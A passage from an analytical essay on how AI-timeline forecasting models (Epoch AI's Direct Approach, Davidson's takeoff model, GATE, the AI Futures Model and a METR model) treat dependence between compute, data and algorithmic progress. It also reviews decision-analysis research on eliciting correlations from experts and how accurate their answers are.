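A few of the model's equations connect its parts. For example, spending levels off as it approaches a limited share of world output, and developers replace chips sooner when hardware improves quickly. But no equation connects spending or compute to algorithmic progress, and the published specification draws each parameter independently from its own distribution. The values come from historical estimates and from internal polls of Epoch AI's staff, which covered one parameter at a time and so cannot show what the staff think about dependence. Researchers have also compared some of the model's inputs with forecasts from a tournament, again one input at a time.

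In this model's specification, algorithmic growth has a standard deviation of about 0.25 OOMs a year and spending growth about 0.06, though these figures predate an October 2023 update to the growth rates. A correlation of 0.5 between the two would widen the standard deviation of their sum by only about 11%, ignoring the limits. Correlation matters little when one input is responsible for most of the uncertainty, because the covariance term contains the product of the two standard deviations.

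Assuming independence may have more effect on the compute requirement. The model uses the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the penalty for a small model is A / N^α. It draws A from a distribution with mean 306 and standard deviation 25, and separately draws α from one with mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.05. For a model with 10 billion parameters, raising α by 0.05 divides this penalty by 3.2. To keep the predicted loss at that size the same, A would have to be 3.2 times as large, and the simulation will almost never draw such a value.

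Many of the simulated curves therefore fit real models of that size badly, so they probably exaggerate the uncertainty about the requirement. Some of the extra spread may be deliberate. Epoch AI calls its values for these parameters illustrative and highly speculative, because the original curve came from internet text and the forecast concerns scientific work.

The model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Epoch AI describes it as a simple extrapolation of trends and says that its results are not the authors' overall view. It also warns that such a model can give wider distributions than one with explicit economic feedback, and can overstate the chance of very late dates. Feedback can narrow a forecast, even though positive dependence widens it in the arithmetic above, because feedback can also speed up progress along the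 way and so shorten the slowest scenarios.

### Models that link the inputs

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's framework by linking the inputs. His question was how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His Full Takeoff Model starts from an identity:

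growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending

In this model, research spending improves both hardware and software (meaning algorithmic efficiency), with diminishing returns. As AI automates more tasks, it speeds up both kinds of research and the wider economy, and a larger economy spends more on training. The model does not include data as an input.

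These links change the central forecast a good deal. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20% automation. In his model, crossing that gap takes about 12 years with human investment alone, but about five when the feedback from automation is included.

Davidson supplied the distributions for the Monte Carlo analysis, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the results of 10,000 draws. The code for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* treats each parameter's aggressive, best-guess and conservative values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of its distribution. It also lets users set rank correlations between "buckets", or groups of parameters, in a tab of their copy of the input spreadsheet.

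Grouping makes sense, because a model with 30 uncertain parameters would have 435 pairs to consider. But users have to choose the correlations themselves, and the instructions give no evidence for any particular value. The code's sensitivity analysis can't show how much the correlations matter, because it changes one parameter at a time and holds the rest at their best guesses.

Two parameters in this model are also logically dependent, because the gap between 20% and full automation cannot be larger than the whole distance from today's AI to full automation. If a run draws a low requirement for full automation, it cannot also have a large gap. According to Davidson, this restriction lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to about 3.3, and the median crossing time from five years to about four. Dependence moves the median here because ruling out impossible combinations also changes the distribution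 of the gap itself. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work lowers the median crossing time further, to about three years.

In *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, an imaginary planner chooses all saving and investment to give people the most consumption over time. The planner has perfect foresight in the basic version, so each set of parameter values produces a single path. Compute and algorithms depend on each other along that path because the planner funds both, but there is no probability distribution over parameters to which a correlation could apply.

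In an optional extension, the planner is unsure how much compute automation will require and learns from results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment, so the planner's beliefs about the compute requirement would affect both compute and algorithmic progress. A simulation that sampled the requirement and the growth rates separately would miss this effect.

Epoch AI says it uses a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work, and a single measure of algorithmic progress to keep the model manageable. It acknowledges that this single measure cannot show how algorithmic gains vary with scale, which is the kind of dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found. In a separate note, Epoch AI recommends using the model for broad patterns, since its numerical predictions are much less reliable.

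The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and then AI research as a whole. The modellers supply future compute and human labour as inputs, and divide compute in fixed shares between training, experiments and running AI coders. The compute for experiments and the coding labour determine how many experiments an AI developer can run. Algorithmic efficiency depends on the number of experiments and on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better algorithms and more training compute produce AI that does more of the coding and has better research taste.

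The group's previous model, published with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, counted labour, but not experimental compute, as an input to software progress. Adding experimental compute moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about a year, so here too the choice of equations affected the central forecast.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a similar idea with fewer parts. If S is algorithmic efficiency, C compute, L human labour and f the share of research tasks that AI can do, efficiency improves at the rate

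dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Humans work only on the research tasks that AI can't do, so when AI takes over half of the tasks, the labour on each remaining task doubles. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve with effective compute, C × S. Extra compute therefore helps algorithmic progress directly, through C^ζ, and indirectly, by automating more of the research.

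The AI Futures modellers also specified correlations between some of their uncertain parameters. In their simulations, parameter values that make coding ability improve quickly tend to occur together with values that make research taste improve quickly. They chose these correlations themselves and say that many of their parameter values are intuitive guesses.

The feedback from AI's research taste to further progress is at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The correlations explain only part of this difference, because some parameters strengthen the effects of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives.

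Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, doubts that the link goes this way. He suggests that if automation comes late, developers will have built up so much compute by then that progress could be extremely fast afterwards. He is questioning the sign of the dependence, and says he wants to think about it further. In January 2026, corrections to the comparison with the *AI 2027* model moved the new model's dates back slightly and made its later progress a little slower.

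| Model | Links in the equations | How it treats uncertainty | Correlation between uncertain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors (2020) | None between spending, hardware prices and algorithms | Wide distribution for the compute requirement | None |
| Direct Approach (2023) | World output limits spending; no link between compute and algorithms | Draws each parameter separately | None |
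| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Research spending and automation improve software and hardware | Draws parameters from Davidson's distributions | Rank correlations between groups, set in a spreadsheet |
| *GATE* (2025) | Investment funds compute and research; output funds investment | One path for each set of values; optional uncertainty about automation | None in the basic version |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | Experiments, labour and research taste improve algorithms | Draws parameters from the modellers' distributions | Between coding and research-taste parameters, chosen by the modellers |

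### Adjusting the intervals by judgement

Some modellers widen their intervals by hand. In the middle 80% of Davidson's simulations, going from 20% to full automation takes between 0.8 and 12.5 years. His personal interval is 0.3 to 20 years, which he widened mainly to allow for sudden jumps in ability near full automation and for delays in deploying AI, neither of which the model covers.

Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures modellers, moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2030 in the model to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, partly because of how the model handles data. It implicitly assumes that progress on data is proportional to algorithmic progress. Lifland thinks data could hold AI back either more or less than this implies. He guesses that modelling data separately would make the forecast slightly later, at least if developers cannot rely fully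 on synthetic data.

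## How can people be asked about dependence, and how accurate are their answers?

The AI Futures modellers chose their correlations themselves, and the Full Takeoff Model leaves the choice to its users. An analyst could instead ask forecasters how they think compute, data and algorithmic progress are linked. Decision analysts have devised several kinds of question for this and tested them on quantities such as share returns, body measurements and air pollution.

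Suppose a forecaster has given marginal distributions for the compute used in the largest training run in 2030 and for algorithmic efficiency that year, relative to a named model from 2026. To join them with a normal copula, the analyst needs one more number, r, which is the ordinary correlation the two quantities would have if each were transformed to follow a normal distribution.

### Asking for the correlation itself

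The most direct question is "What is the rank correlation between training compute and algorithmic efficiency in 2030?" The conversion is

r = 2 sin(π × rank correlation / 6)

A rank correlation of 0.5 converts to an r of 0.52, and the two numbers never differ by more than about 0.02. The conversion is easy, but only someone who knows what a rank correlation is can understand the question.

Clemen and Reilly describe two ways to help people with some statistical training estimate a correlation. The analyst can show the expert several scatterplots and ask which one looks most like the relationship they have in mind. Or the analyst can ask what percentage of the variation in one quantity the other would explain. An answer of 25% means a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, so the analyst also has to ask whether the relationship is positive or negative.

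A verbal scale avoids statistical terms: "How strong is the relationship between compute and efficiency, from 1 (very strong and negative) through 4 (none) to 7 (very strong and positive)?" Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, used a scale of this kind. According to the 2017 review by Werner and colleagues, they converted answers with the formula

rank correlation = (answer − 4) / 3

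An answer of 5 therefore means 0.33 and an answer of 6 means 0.67, with nothing in between.

Words such as "high" and "medium" dependence get their numerical values by convention. Engineers who study human error use a scale on which "high" dependence between two mistakes means that, once the first has happened, the chance of the second is halfway between its usual value and certainty. On this scale, "high" dependence raises a 50% chance to 75%, "medium" to 57% and "low" to 52.5%. Under a normal copula, these correspond to correlations (r) of about 0.71, 0.22 and 0.08. A forecaster who calls the link between compute and algorithms "medium" may well mean a correlation stronger than 0.22, so the analyst should show the numbers along with the words.

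### Asking what one input implies about the other

Forecasters who rarely think in correlations may find it more natural to answer with probabilities. A conditional exceedance question might read: "Suppose you learn that training compute in 2030 is above your median. What is the chance that algorithmic efficiency is above your median too?"

Under a normal copula, the chance that both quantities exceed their medians is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. Compute has a 50% chance of exceeding its median, so dividing by 1/2 gives the conditional probability, p:

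p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Solving for r gives

r = sin[π(p − 0.5)]

An answer of 70% therefore means that r is sin(0.2π), or about 0.59. Forecaster B gave fast efficiency growth an 80% chance after learning that compute had grown fast, which implies an r of 0.81 if "fast" means above the median. Near independence, r changes quickly with the answer. Moving from 50% to 60% raises r from 0 to 0.31, so rounding to the nearest ten percentage points can leave r uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction.

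The words "suppose you learn" matter because they let the forecaster account for common causes such as investment, which the joint distribution has to include. If she were asked instead to suppose that a government had given developers extra chips, she would have no reason to infer higher investment and might give a lower answer.

People sometimes confuse a conditional probability with its inverse, one of the biases that *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) collects from research on judgement. The mistake does no harm when both thresholds are medians, because the two probabilities are then equal, but it can be serious with other thresholds. If r is 0.59, efficiency has about an 89% chance of being above its median when compute is above its 90th percentile, but compute has only about an 18% chance of being above its 90th percentile when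 efficiency is above its median.

Questions about more extreme values are still useful because they test the choice of copula. If a forecaster gives efficiency a 70% chance of exceeding its median when compute exceeds its own, a normal copula implies about a 38% chance that efficiency exceeds its 90th percentile when compute exceeds its own. If she says 60%, she thinks very fast growth in the two inputs is more closely linked than the normal copula implies. Her answer about the 90th percentiles could matter more than her answer about the medians for a forecast of early arrival dates.

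The conditional percentile format gives the forecaster an exact value for one input: "Suppose training compute in 2030 is at the 90th percentile of your distribution. At what percentile do you expect algorithmic efficiency to be?" With both percentiles written as fractions, the usual linear assumption gives

rank correlation = (expected percentile of efficiency − 0.5) / (given percentile of compute − 0.5)

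An expert can be told that the first quantity is at its 90th percentile and asked which percentile they expect for efficiency. An answer of the 70th percentile implies a rank correlation of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, because the 70th percentile is 20 points above the median and the 90th is 40 points above it. Clemen and Reilly suggest asking about several values of the first quantity and fitting a line to the answers.

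Forecasters can be asked which percentile they would expect one input to be at if another were at its 90th. The answer must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles. A forecaster who answers the 90th has claimed a perfect correlation, probably without meaning to. People tend to assume that a position on one scale implies the same position on another, without allowing for an imperfect relationship, so Clemen and Reilly advise analysts to explain regression toward the mean before asking the question.

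The formula also requires the average of all the percentiles at which efficiency might fall. Many forecasters would probably give the percentile of their new best guess instead, which is closer to a median. Under a normal copula, a new median at the 70th percentile implies a rank correlation of only 0.39. The analyst therefore needs to tell forecasters whether to give the average or the median.

AI researchers often describe the link between compute growth and efficiency growth as a slope, and an analyst can elicit it by asking, "If you raised your forecast of compute growth by one order of magnitude, how much would you raise your forecast of efficiency growth?" The correlation is the slope times the standard deviation of compute growth, divided by the standard deviation of efficiency growth. With the standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 OOMs in the earlier five-year example, a slope of 0.25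 gives a correlation of 0.33.

### Asking about both inputs at once

A joint probability question might be "What is the chance that training compute and algorithmic efficiency will both be above your medians?" Independence means 25%, and the answer can't exceed 50%. If the answer is J,

r = sin[2π(J − 0.25)]

so 35% gives 0.59, the same as 70% in the conditional format.

People find this question hard, although it looks like the simplest of the probability questions. Even a forecaster who considers the inputs independent has to multiply two probabilities to answer correctly, and people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. If that forecaster said 30% instead of 25%, they would appear to believe in an r of 0.31.

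Analysts can also ask forecasters for the chance that the two inputs fall on the same side of their medians, both above or both below. The answer equals the conditional exceedance probability at the medians, so the same conversion applies, but the forecaster doesn't have to imagine first learning that one input is above its median. Werner and colleagues argue in their 2017 review that analysts should use this format more often.

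### Asking about pairs drawn from a population

A concordance question compares two cases. For AI it could be "Pick two frontier developers at random in 2030. Given that the first used more training compute, what is the chance that it also had the higher algorithmic efficiency?" If the answer is P, it converts first to another rank correlation, Kendall's τ, and then to r:

τ = 2P − 1

r = sin(πτ/2)

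An answer of 70% gives a τ of 0.4 and an r of 0.59.

This r describes differences between developers at one date, not uncertainty about how far the whole field will have advanced by 2030. The two correlations could even have opposite signs. Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence that developers who train larger models use compute less efficiently, but high investment could raise both compute and efficiency across the field.

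To ask a concordance question about the future of AI, an analyst would have to ask the forecaster to imagine two separate versions of 2030. Clemen and Reilly illustrate how awkward this is with an endangered species of tree frog. If only one population exists, an expert on the link between its size and the temperature must invent a second, independent population with its own size and temperature. They recommend concordance questions when there are real cases to draw from, such as people or share returns. They warn that the format may be less useful for one-time events such as an extinction or global warming, and the state of AI in 2030 is also a one-time event.

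The table compares the formats, using the conversions above.

| Question about compute and efficiency | Answer if independent | Answer for an r of 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0.57 |
| Strength on a seven-point scale | 4 | 5.7, so 6 in practice |
| Chance that efficiency beats its median if compute does | 50% | 70% |
| Expected percentile of efficiency if compute is at its 90th | 50th | 73rd |
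| Chance that both beat their medians | 25% | 35% |
| Chance that the case with more compute also has higher efficiency | 50% | 70% |

### Adding a third input

To include data, an analyst can ask about two more pairs of inputs or condition on two inputs at once, as in "Suppose compute and data are both above your medians. What is the chance that efficiency is too?" The forecaster's earlier answers limit her answer to this question. If she said that, when compute is high, efficiency has a 70% chance of being high and data has an 80% chance, her new answer must be between 62.5% and 87.5%, because otherwise no joint distribution fits all three. The analyst can calculate this range during the interview and show it to her, but this makes the question less intuitive.

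Another option is to ask experts for ratios, such as how strong the correlation between data and efficiency is relative to the correlation between compute and efficiency. Researchers who developed this method found that many experts still estimated each correlation separately and then worked out the ratio.

Correlations that are only just coherent can also imply things that few forecasters would intend. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.9 for compute and efficiency, 0.9 for compute and data, and 0.65 for data and efficiency. This set is coherent, since the last figure is above the minimum of 0.62. But it implies that, once compute is known, more data means much lower efficiency, and learning the amount of data would cut the remaining uncertainty about efficiency almost by half. Clemen and Reilly warn that sets like this can make a model's results look deceptively precise.

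### How accurate are the answers?

Clemen and Reilly ran a small test in November 1997 with 58 business students (30 MBA students and 28 undergraduates). All had encountered correlation before, but only seven in each group had worked in the securities industry. The students answered direct, concordance and conditional percentile questions about three pairs of monthly share returns. For each pair, they saw the separate distributions of the two returns but no scatterplot. Clemen and Reilly calculated the true correlations from 20 years of data.

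| Pair of returns | True correlation | Average direct answer | Average error: direct | Average error: concordance | Average error: percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Chrysler and a car-industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Chrysler and Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| All pairs | | | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

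On average, the students put the three pairs in the right order with every format, but they underestimated the two strong correlations. The format made almost no difference to accuracy. They rated the direct question somewhat easier than the others (3.0 compared with about 3.8 on a seven-point scale of difficulty).

The students' average error of about 0.24 was much smaller than the 0.62 they would have got by treating every pair as independent, but only slightly smaller than the 0.26 they would have got by answering 0.74 every time. The second comparison is a little unfair, because no student could have known in advance that 0.74 was the best single answer. It still suggests that the students did well mostly because they expected share returns to move together, and less because they could tell one pair from another. They also disagreed widely about the weakest pair, Chrysler and Eli Lilly.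 Their average direct answer for that pair was only 0.08 too high, but the typical student was wrong by 0.32.

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler then ran two larger comparisons of six formats. They asked MBA students with some statistical training about height and weight, individual shares and share indices. Direct estimation was the most accurate format, and its answers varied less between people than those from other formats. It produced no mathematically inconsistent answers, and participants found it the easiest.

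Their results for the other formats were mixed. The 2017 review reports that the verbal scale did well on both accuracy and consistency, and that concordance questions were reasonably accurate and rarely produced inconsistencies. Conditional probability came fourth of the six for accuracy and was among the worst for consistency. Joint probability was the least accurate, and participants quite often gave answers outside the possible range. *Assessing dependence* also found that averaging one person's answers from several formats improved accuracy, but *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* later found that adding people generally helps much more than adding formats.

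*Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts* (Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm, 2014) describes a later experiment with a harder problem. Nine graduate students with formal statistical training and five researchers answered questions about sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations in five zones and fine particles in the air at a monitoring site in Alabama. The experimenters used two datasets, one that followed the real relationships and one in which they had changed the strengths of the correlations and made one of them negative.

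The participants received both datasets, with background information, a week before a half-day workshop. Each person then answered conditional exceedance questions about one dataset and correlation questions about the other. For the correlation questions, participants first gave a single rank correlation and then gave ratios. For the exceedance questions, they considered the samples in which emissions from one zone were above the median, and estimated how many of those samples also had a particle level above its median. Later questions added conditions until participants had to consider all five zones together.

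| Dataset | Average error: correlation and ratios | Average error: conditional exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| Real relationships | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Altered relationships | 0.46 | 0.49 |

These errors are large for people who had the data in advance. The seven unconditional correlations that correspond to the links in the real dataset average only about 0.35. However, the questions here were harder than the students' questions about shares, because most concerned correlations that remain after allowing for other variables. Errors showed some sign of growing with the number of conditions, but this was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

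The correlation and ratio questions did significantly better than the exceedance questions on the real dataset. The comparison is between two groups of seven people, so differences between the people could explain some of the gap. When Morales-Nápoles and colleagues measured how far each person's complete set of correlations was from the true set, they found no significant difference between the question formats. The complete set is arguably what matters for building a joint distribution.

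They also tested whether people who are good at judging single quantities are good at judging dependence. Each participant gave ranges for ten quantities with known answers, and received a calibration score from 0 to 1 for how well the ranges matched the true values. The best of the 14 scored 0.71, and a standard method of weighting experts would have given that person all the weight in their group of seven. On dependence, the same person came sixth of seven on one dataset and last on the other. The participant who came first on one dataset and second on the other had a calibration score of 0.0006.

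The pattern is similar across all respondents. In the four sets of answers, the rank correlation between people's calibration scores and their accuracy about dependence ranges from roughly −0.3 to 0.2. With only seven people in each set, these results can't rule out a moderate relationship. But an analyst shouldn't assume that a forecaster with a good record on training compute will also be good at judging the dependence between compute and algorithmic progress.

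### Is it best to ask for a correlation directly?

Researchers disagree about whether people can reliably estimate dependence directly. The 2017 review cites several authors who consider such estimates unreliable, including Kadane and Wolfson (1998) and Morgan, Henrion and Small (1992). Some statisticians also object in principle to asking for a correlation because nobody can observe one, whereas people can observe whether two events both happened.

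The experimental evidence for direct estimates is less extensive than it may appear. The review counts Clemen and Reilly's test as support, but the three formats had almost equal errors in it, and Clemen and Reilly did not argue for any of them. The review also counts an experiment by Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010), which compared five techniques on life expectancy, height and weight, and vehicle breakdowns. As the review describes it, the most accurate technique in that experiment was closer to the slope question above than to a direct estimate, because participants said how their expectation for one quantity would change if they raised their expectation for the other.

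In 1982, Gokhale and Press asked people to judge correlations from scatterplots, and summaries of their experiment conflict. Clemen and Reilly cite it as evidence that people with statistical training can do this reasonably accurately, but Werner and colleagues write in their review that it showed even trained statisticians have difficulty.

*Assessing dependence* is therefore the main evidence for direct estimates, with some support from the air-pollution data. Participants in both experiments had statistical training, which the review suggests is the main reason direct questions did well. Direct questions are a sensible starting point for forecasters who use correlations in their work. For an expert on chip supply or data licensing, who may not work with correlations, the verbal scale or a question about medians seems safer.

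Clemen and Reilly recommend combining formats. The analyst can take a first answer, calculate what it implies in another format, and ask if the forecaster agrees. For example, if a forecaster gives a correlation of 0.6, the analyst can tell her that this implies about a 70% chance that efficiency will be above its median if compute is above its own. If that sounds too high, she can change the correlation. The analyst can also show her a scatterplot simulated from her answer.

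### Does training help?

Each format requires some training. People who give correlations have to understand what the number measures, people who give conditional percentiles have to understand regression toward the mean, and people who answer concordance questions have to understand which two cases they are comparing.

Clemen and colleagues found that training in a particular format improved accuracy somewhat, as did experience with the quantities. In an earlier experiment, Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) gave participants a joint probability table to fill in, which greatly reduced the inconsistencies in their conditional probabilities. The table of Forecaster A's and Forecaster B's beliefs is of this kind. Its rows and columns must add up to the marginal probabilities, so a forecaster who raises one cell has to adjust the others.

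The 2018 chapter by Werner and colleagues recommends that analysts familiarise experts with the question format beforehand, give them practice questions with feedback, add exercises based on simulation, explain the common biases, and use frequencies where possible. Most of this advice comes from research on other kinds of judgement. *Eliciting dependence for probabilistic uncertainty modelling*, a thesis from the University of Strathclyde, lists training among the less explored parts of the subject. The air-pollution experiment is also a reason for caution, since its participants made large errors despite having statistical backgrounds, preparation and questions phrased as counts.

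### What carries over to AI forecasting

Most participants in these experiments could draw on experience or data. People see the relationship between height and weight every day, and business students know that the main American share indices rise and fall together. Nobody has similar experience of how compute and algorithms move together over five-year periods, and the historical record is too short to make up for that lack. Errors may therefore be larger than about 0.25 for AI inputs.

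The experiments also had a right answer, calculated from many observations, whereas in 2030 there will be only one value for compute and one for efficiency. If compute is above a forecaster's median for compute and efficiency is below her median for efficiency, that doesn't show that she was wrong to put r at 0.59, because she gave that outcome a 15% chance. Before 2030, an analyst can check that her answers are coherent and that different question formats lead to similar correlations. These checks test whether the analyst has recorded her beliefs faithfully, but not whether the beliefs are accurate.

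A forecaster may also overstate dependence because a causal explanation, such as the need for chips to run experiments, comes easily to mind. People tend to overestimate conditional probabilities when they think the first event causes the second, and they sometimes see correlations because they expect them. Forecasters may also give too much weight to years when both inputs grew fast and too little to years when only one did. However, the students underestimated strong correlations between share returns. It is hard to say whether overstating or understating dependence would be more common in AI forecasts.

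The 2018 chapter suggests having experts consider alternative scenarios so that they don't rely on a single story. For AI, the analyst could ask the forecaster to describe how training compute could be very high in 2030 but algorithmic efficiency disappointing, perhaps because companies shifted chips from experiments to their largest training runs. If she can think of several plausible ways this could happen, she may want to lower her first answer.

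Answers with moderate errors can still be useful. In the earlier five-year example, the chance of at least 6.5 OOMs of effective compute growth was 10.9% with a correlation of 0.5. A forecaster who estimated the correlation 0.25 too low or too high would get 8.9% or 12.6%, both closer to 10.9% than the 6.7% obtained by assuming independence. With an error of 0.46, the average for the correlation and ratio questions about the altered air-pollution data, the range widens to between 7% and 14%, and the lower end is almost no better than assuming independence.

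Clemen and Reilly found something similar in a worked example about an airline owner deciding whether to buy a used aircraft. They moved four correlations up or down by 0.25 in every combination and discarded the few sets that were incoherent. In half of the remaining cases, expected profit stayed within 7% of its original value and its standard deviation within 13%. Ignoring the correlations overstated the standard deviation by 17%.

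Both examples assume that the forecaster knows roughly how strong the dependence is. According to the 2018 chapter, when experts know little about the problem, their judgements may remain unreliable no matter how well the analyst runs the process.

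## What can a specialist in one input say about the others?

In the experiments on share prices and body measurements, most participants knew about as much about one quantity as the other. AI specialists usually know more about one input than the others, and even a perfect forecast of compute would provide almost no information about how it is linked to algorithmic progress.

### What marginal distributions leave open

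Suppose a chip analyst gives training compute a 10% chance of growing very fast to 2030, an algorithms researcher gives algorithmic efficiency the same chance, and nobody could improve on either estimate. The chance that both grow very fast is 1% if the two are independent, 10% if very fast growth in one always comes with very fast growth in the other, and zero if they never coincide.

These limits are an example of the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For any two events A and B,

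max[0, P(A) + P(B) − 1] ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min[P(A), P(B)]

The upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit rises above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, which forces the events to overlap. Two events with a 90% chance each therefore have between an 80% and a 90% chance of both happening. With good marginal distributions, we can estimate the joint probability well for likely events but very poorly for unlikely ones, and forecasts of very early AI depend on unlikely combinations.

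The range for totals is wide too. In the earlier five-year example, compute grows by 3 OOMs on average and efficiency by 2, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6. Given only those two normal distributions, the chance of at least 6.5 OOMs of effective compute growth could be anywhere from almost zero to about 28%. The upper limit is twice the 14% that perfect correlation gives, because a copula can concentrate the dependence on the combinations that pass the threshold. Any copula can join any set of marginal distributions, as Werner and colleagues explain in their 2018 chapter, so better forecasts of the separate inputs don't rule any copula out.

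With three inputs, even knowing the chances for each input and each pair doesn't determine the chance for all three. If compute, data and efficiency each have a 10% chance of growing very fast, and each pair has a 5% chance of doing so together, the chance that all three do could be anywhere from 0 to 5%.

### Response knowledge and joint knowledge

Specialists know something about how their own input depends on the others. An algorithms researcher who has seen her team run short of chips can estimate how much less it discovered, and so how algorithmic progress would change if compute changed by a stated amount. To judge how the two will change together, she would also need to know, among other things, how likely that change in compute is and how compute would respond in turn to the change in algorithmic progress.

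A simple example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that over several years each extra OOM of compute raises efficiency by 0.3 OOMs, because researchers can run more experiments. Each extra OOM of efficiency also raises compute by 0.3 OOMs, because better models attract more investment. Measuring both as differences from their expected values, we have

efficiency = 0.3 × compute + u

compute = 0.3 × efficiency + v

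Here u and v stand for everything else that affects each input. If they are independent and equally variable, solving the two equations gives

efficiency = (u + 0.3v) / 0.91

compute = (v + 0.3u) / 0.91

and the correlation between compute and efficiency is (0.3 + 0.3) / (1 + 0.09), or 0.55. An algorithms researcher who knew only the first equation, and assumed that nothing flowed back, would put it at 0.29. Her estimate of the response would be exactly right and her correlation would be about half the true one. If investors' moods also moved u and v together, she would be further off.

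Specialists may also struggle to isolate the effect of changing one input alone. Kelley and Athy (2009) had people observe events in some tasks and intervene in others. Participants' causal judgements followed the correlations they had observed, rather than the probabilities in the intervention tasks. An algorithms researcher whose budget for chips has always grown with her budget for staff might likewise credit the chips with gains that came from both. Her estimate of the effect of adding chips alone would then be too high, though it might be closer to the correlation.

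Specialist knowledge can also change the right correlation. Suppose investment affects compute and efficiency equally, and each input has other influences that are as uncertain as investment. A generalist without special knowledge of investment should then put the correlation at 0.5. A chip analyst who has seen enough order books to halve the variance of her investment forecast should put it at 0.33, because less of her remaining uncertainty is shared between the inputs. If she used the generalist's 0.5 with her narrower forecast of compute, she would overstate the dependence.

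### Three specialists and the same question

Three specialists might each estimate how much algorithmic efficiency would grow over the next five years if training compute grew half as fast as expected.

The chip specialist can say a lot about the first sentence because she knows about factory delays, export rules and power supply, and can judge which of them would be most likely to cause such a slowdown. She can judge the second sentence only from what she has read, perhaps that researchers need chips for experiments.

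The data specialist knows neither compute nor algorithms well, but she knows how developers choose datasets. If compute grew more slowly, developers who followed the Chinchilla rule would expand their datasets more slowly too. She might expect them to put the effort they saved into choosing better text, which would raise measured efficiency, but she might just as easily expect companies with less compute to cut their data budgets. She can't tell which from her specialty, because it depends on what the companies can still afford.

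The algorithms researcher is the obvious person to ask, since the question is about her own input. To use what she knows about experiments, she first has to decide whether her team would have fewer chips, whether it would still be hiring, and whether its best people would be working on something else. The question doesn't specify any of this, so she will probably imagine one kind of slowdown and answer for that.

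### Why the reason for the condition matters

Compute could grow slowly because of an export ban, weak demand for AI, or a voluntary pause by developers. Whitfill and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the version with human researchers, efficiency depends on experimental compute and research staff, not directly on the size of the largest training run. The table starts from efficiency growth of 0.48 OOMs a year, and the assumptions in its second column are illustrative.

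| Why training compute grows half as fast | Experimental compute and staff | Efficiency growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Export ban | Experimental compute grows half as fast; hiring continues | 1.7 OOMs |
| Weak demand | Both grow half as fast | 1.2 OOMs |
| Voluntary pause on the largest training runs | Both grow as before | 2.4 OOMs |

Without a slowdown, efficiency would also grow by 2.4 OOMs. An export ban or weak demand therefore implies positive dependence between compute and efficiency, while the pause implies none. A pause could imply negative dependence if developers moved the idle chips to experiments. A pause that also covered research would be more like weak demand. The model leaves out the possibility that an export ban might push researchers to work harder on efficiency.

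The answer to the original question is an average over these reasons:

expected efficiency given low compute = sum over reasons of (probability of the reason given low compute × expected efficiency given low compute and that reason)

If low compute has a 70% chance of resulting from weak demand, 20% from a ban and 10% from a pause, the average is 1.4 OOMs. If the chances are instead 20% for weak demand, 20% for a ban and 60% for a pause, the average is 2.0 OOMs. Both averages use the same beliefs about algorithmic research. The chip specialist is better placed to judge the probabilities and the algorithms researcher to judge the outcomes, so neither can do the whole calculation well alone.

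People change their causal judgements with the background, even when nobody tells them to. Werner and colleagues retell an example by the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth in which a hammer hits a watch and the glass breaks. Most people name the hammer as the cause, but if the same thing happens during testing in a watch factory, they more often blame a defect in the glass. Two specialists answering a question about compute can disagree for the same reason if they assume different backgrounds without saying so, and the analyst will see their different numbers but not the assumptions behind them.

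Stating the reason helps but doesn't remove all disagreement. Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective models of the macroeconomy*, asked 6,500 American households and 1,500 experts how economic shocks would affect unemployment and inflation. An earlier version of the study names four shocks: to monetary policy, government spending, taxes and the price of oil. Everyone received the same information about the size of the shocks and the recent state of the economy, yet beliefs varied widely, even about whether unemployment or inflation would rise or fall. People seem to have disagreed partly because they thought of different channels through which a shock would spread. An analyst who specifies an export ban should therefore also ask the specialist which channel she has in mind.

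### Judging a link from data and from theory

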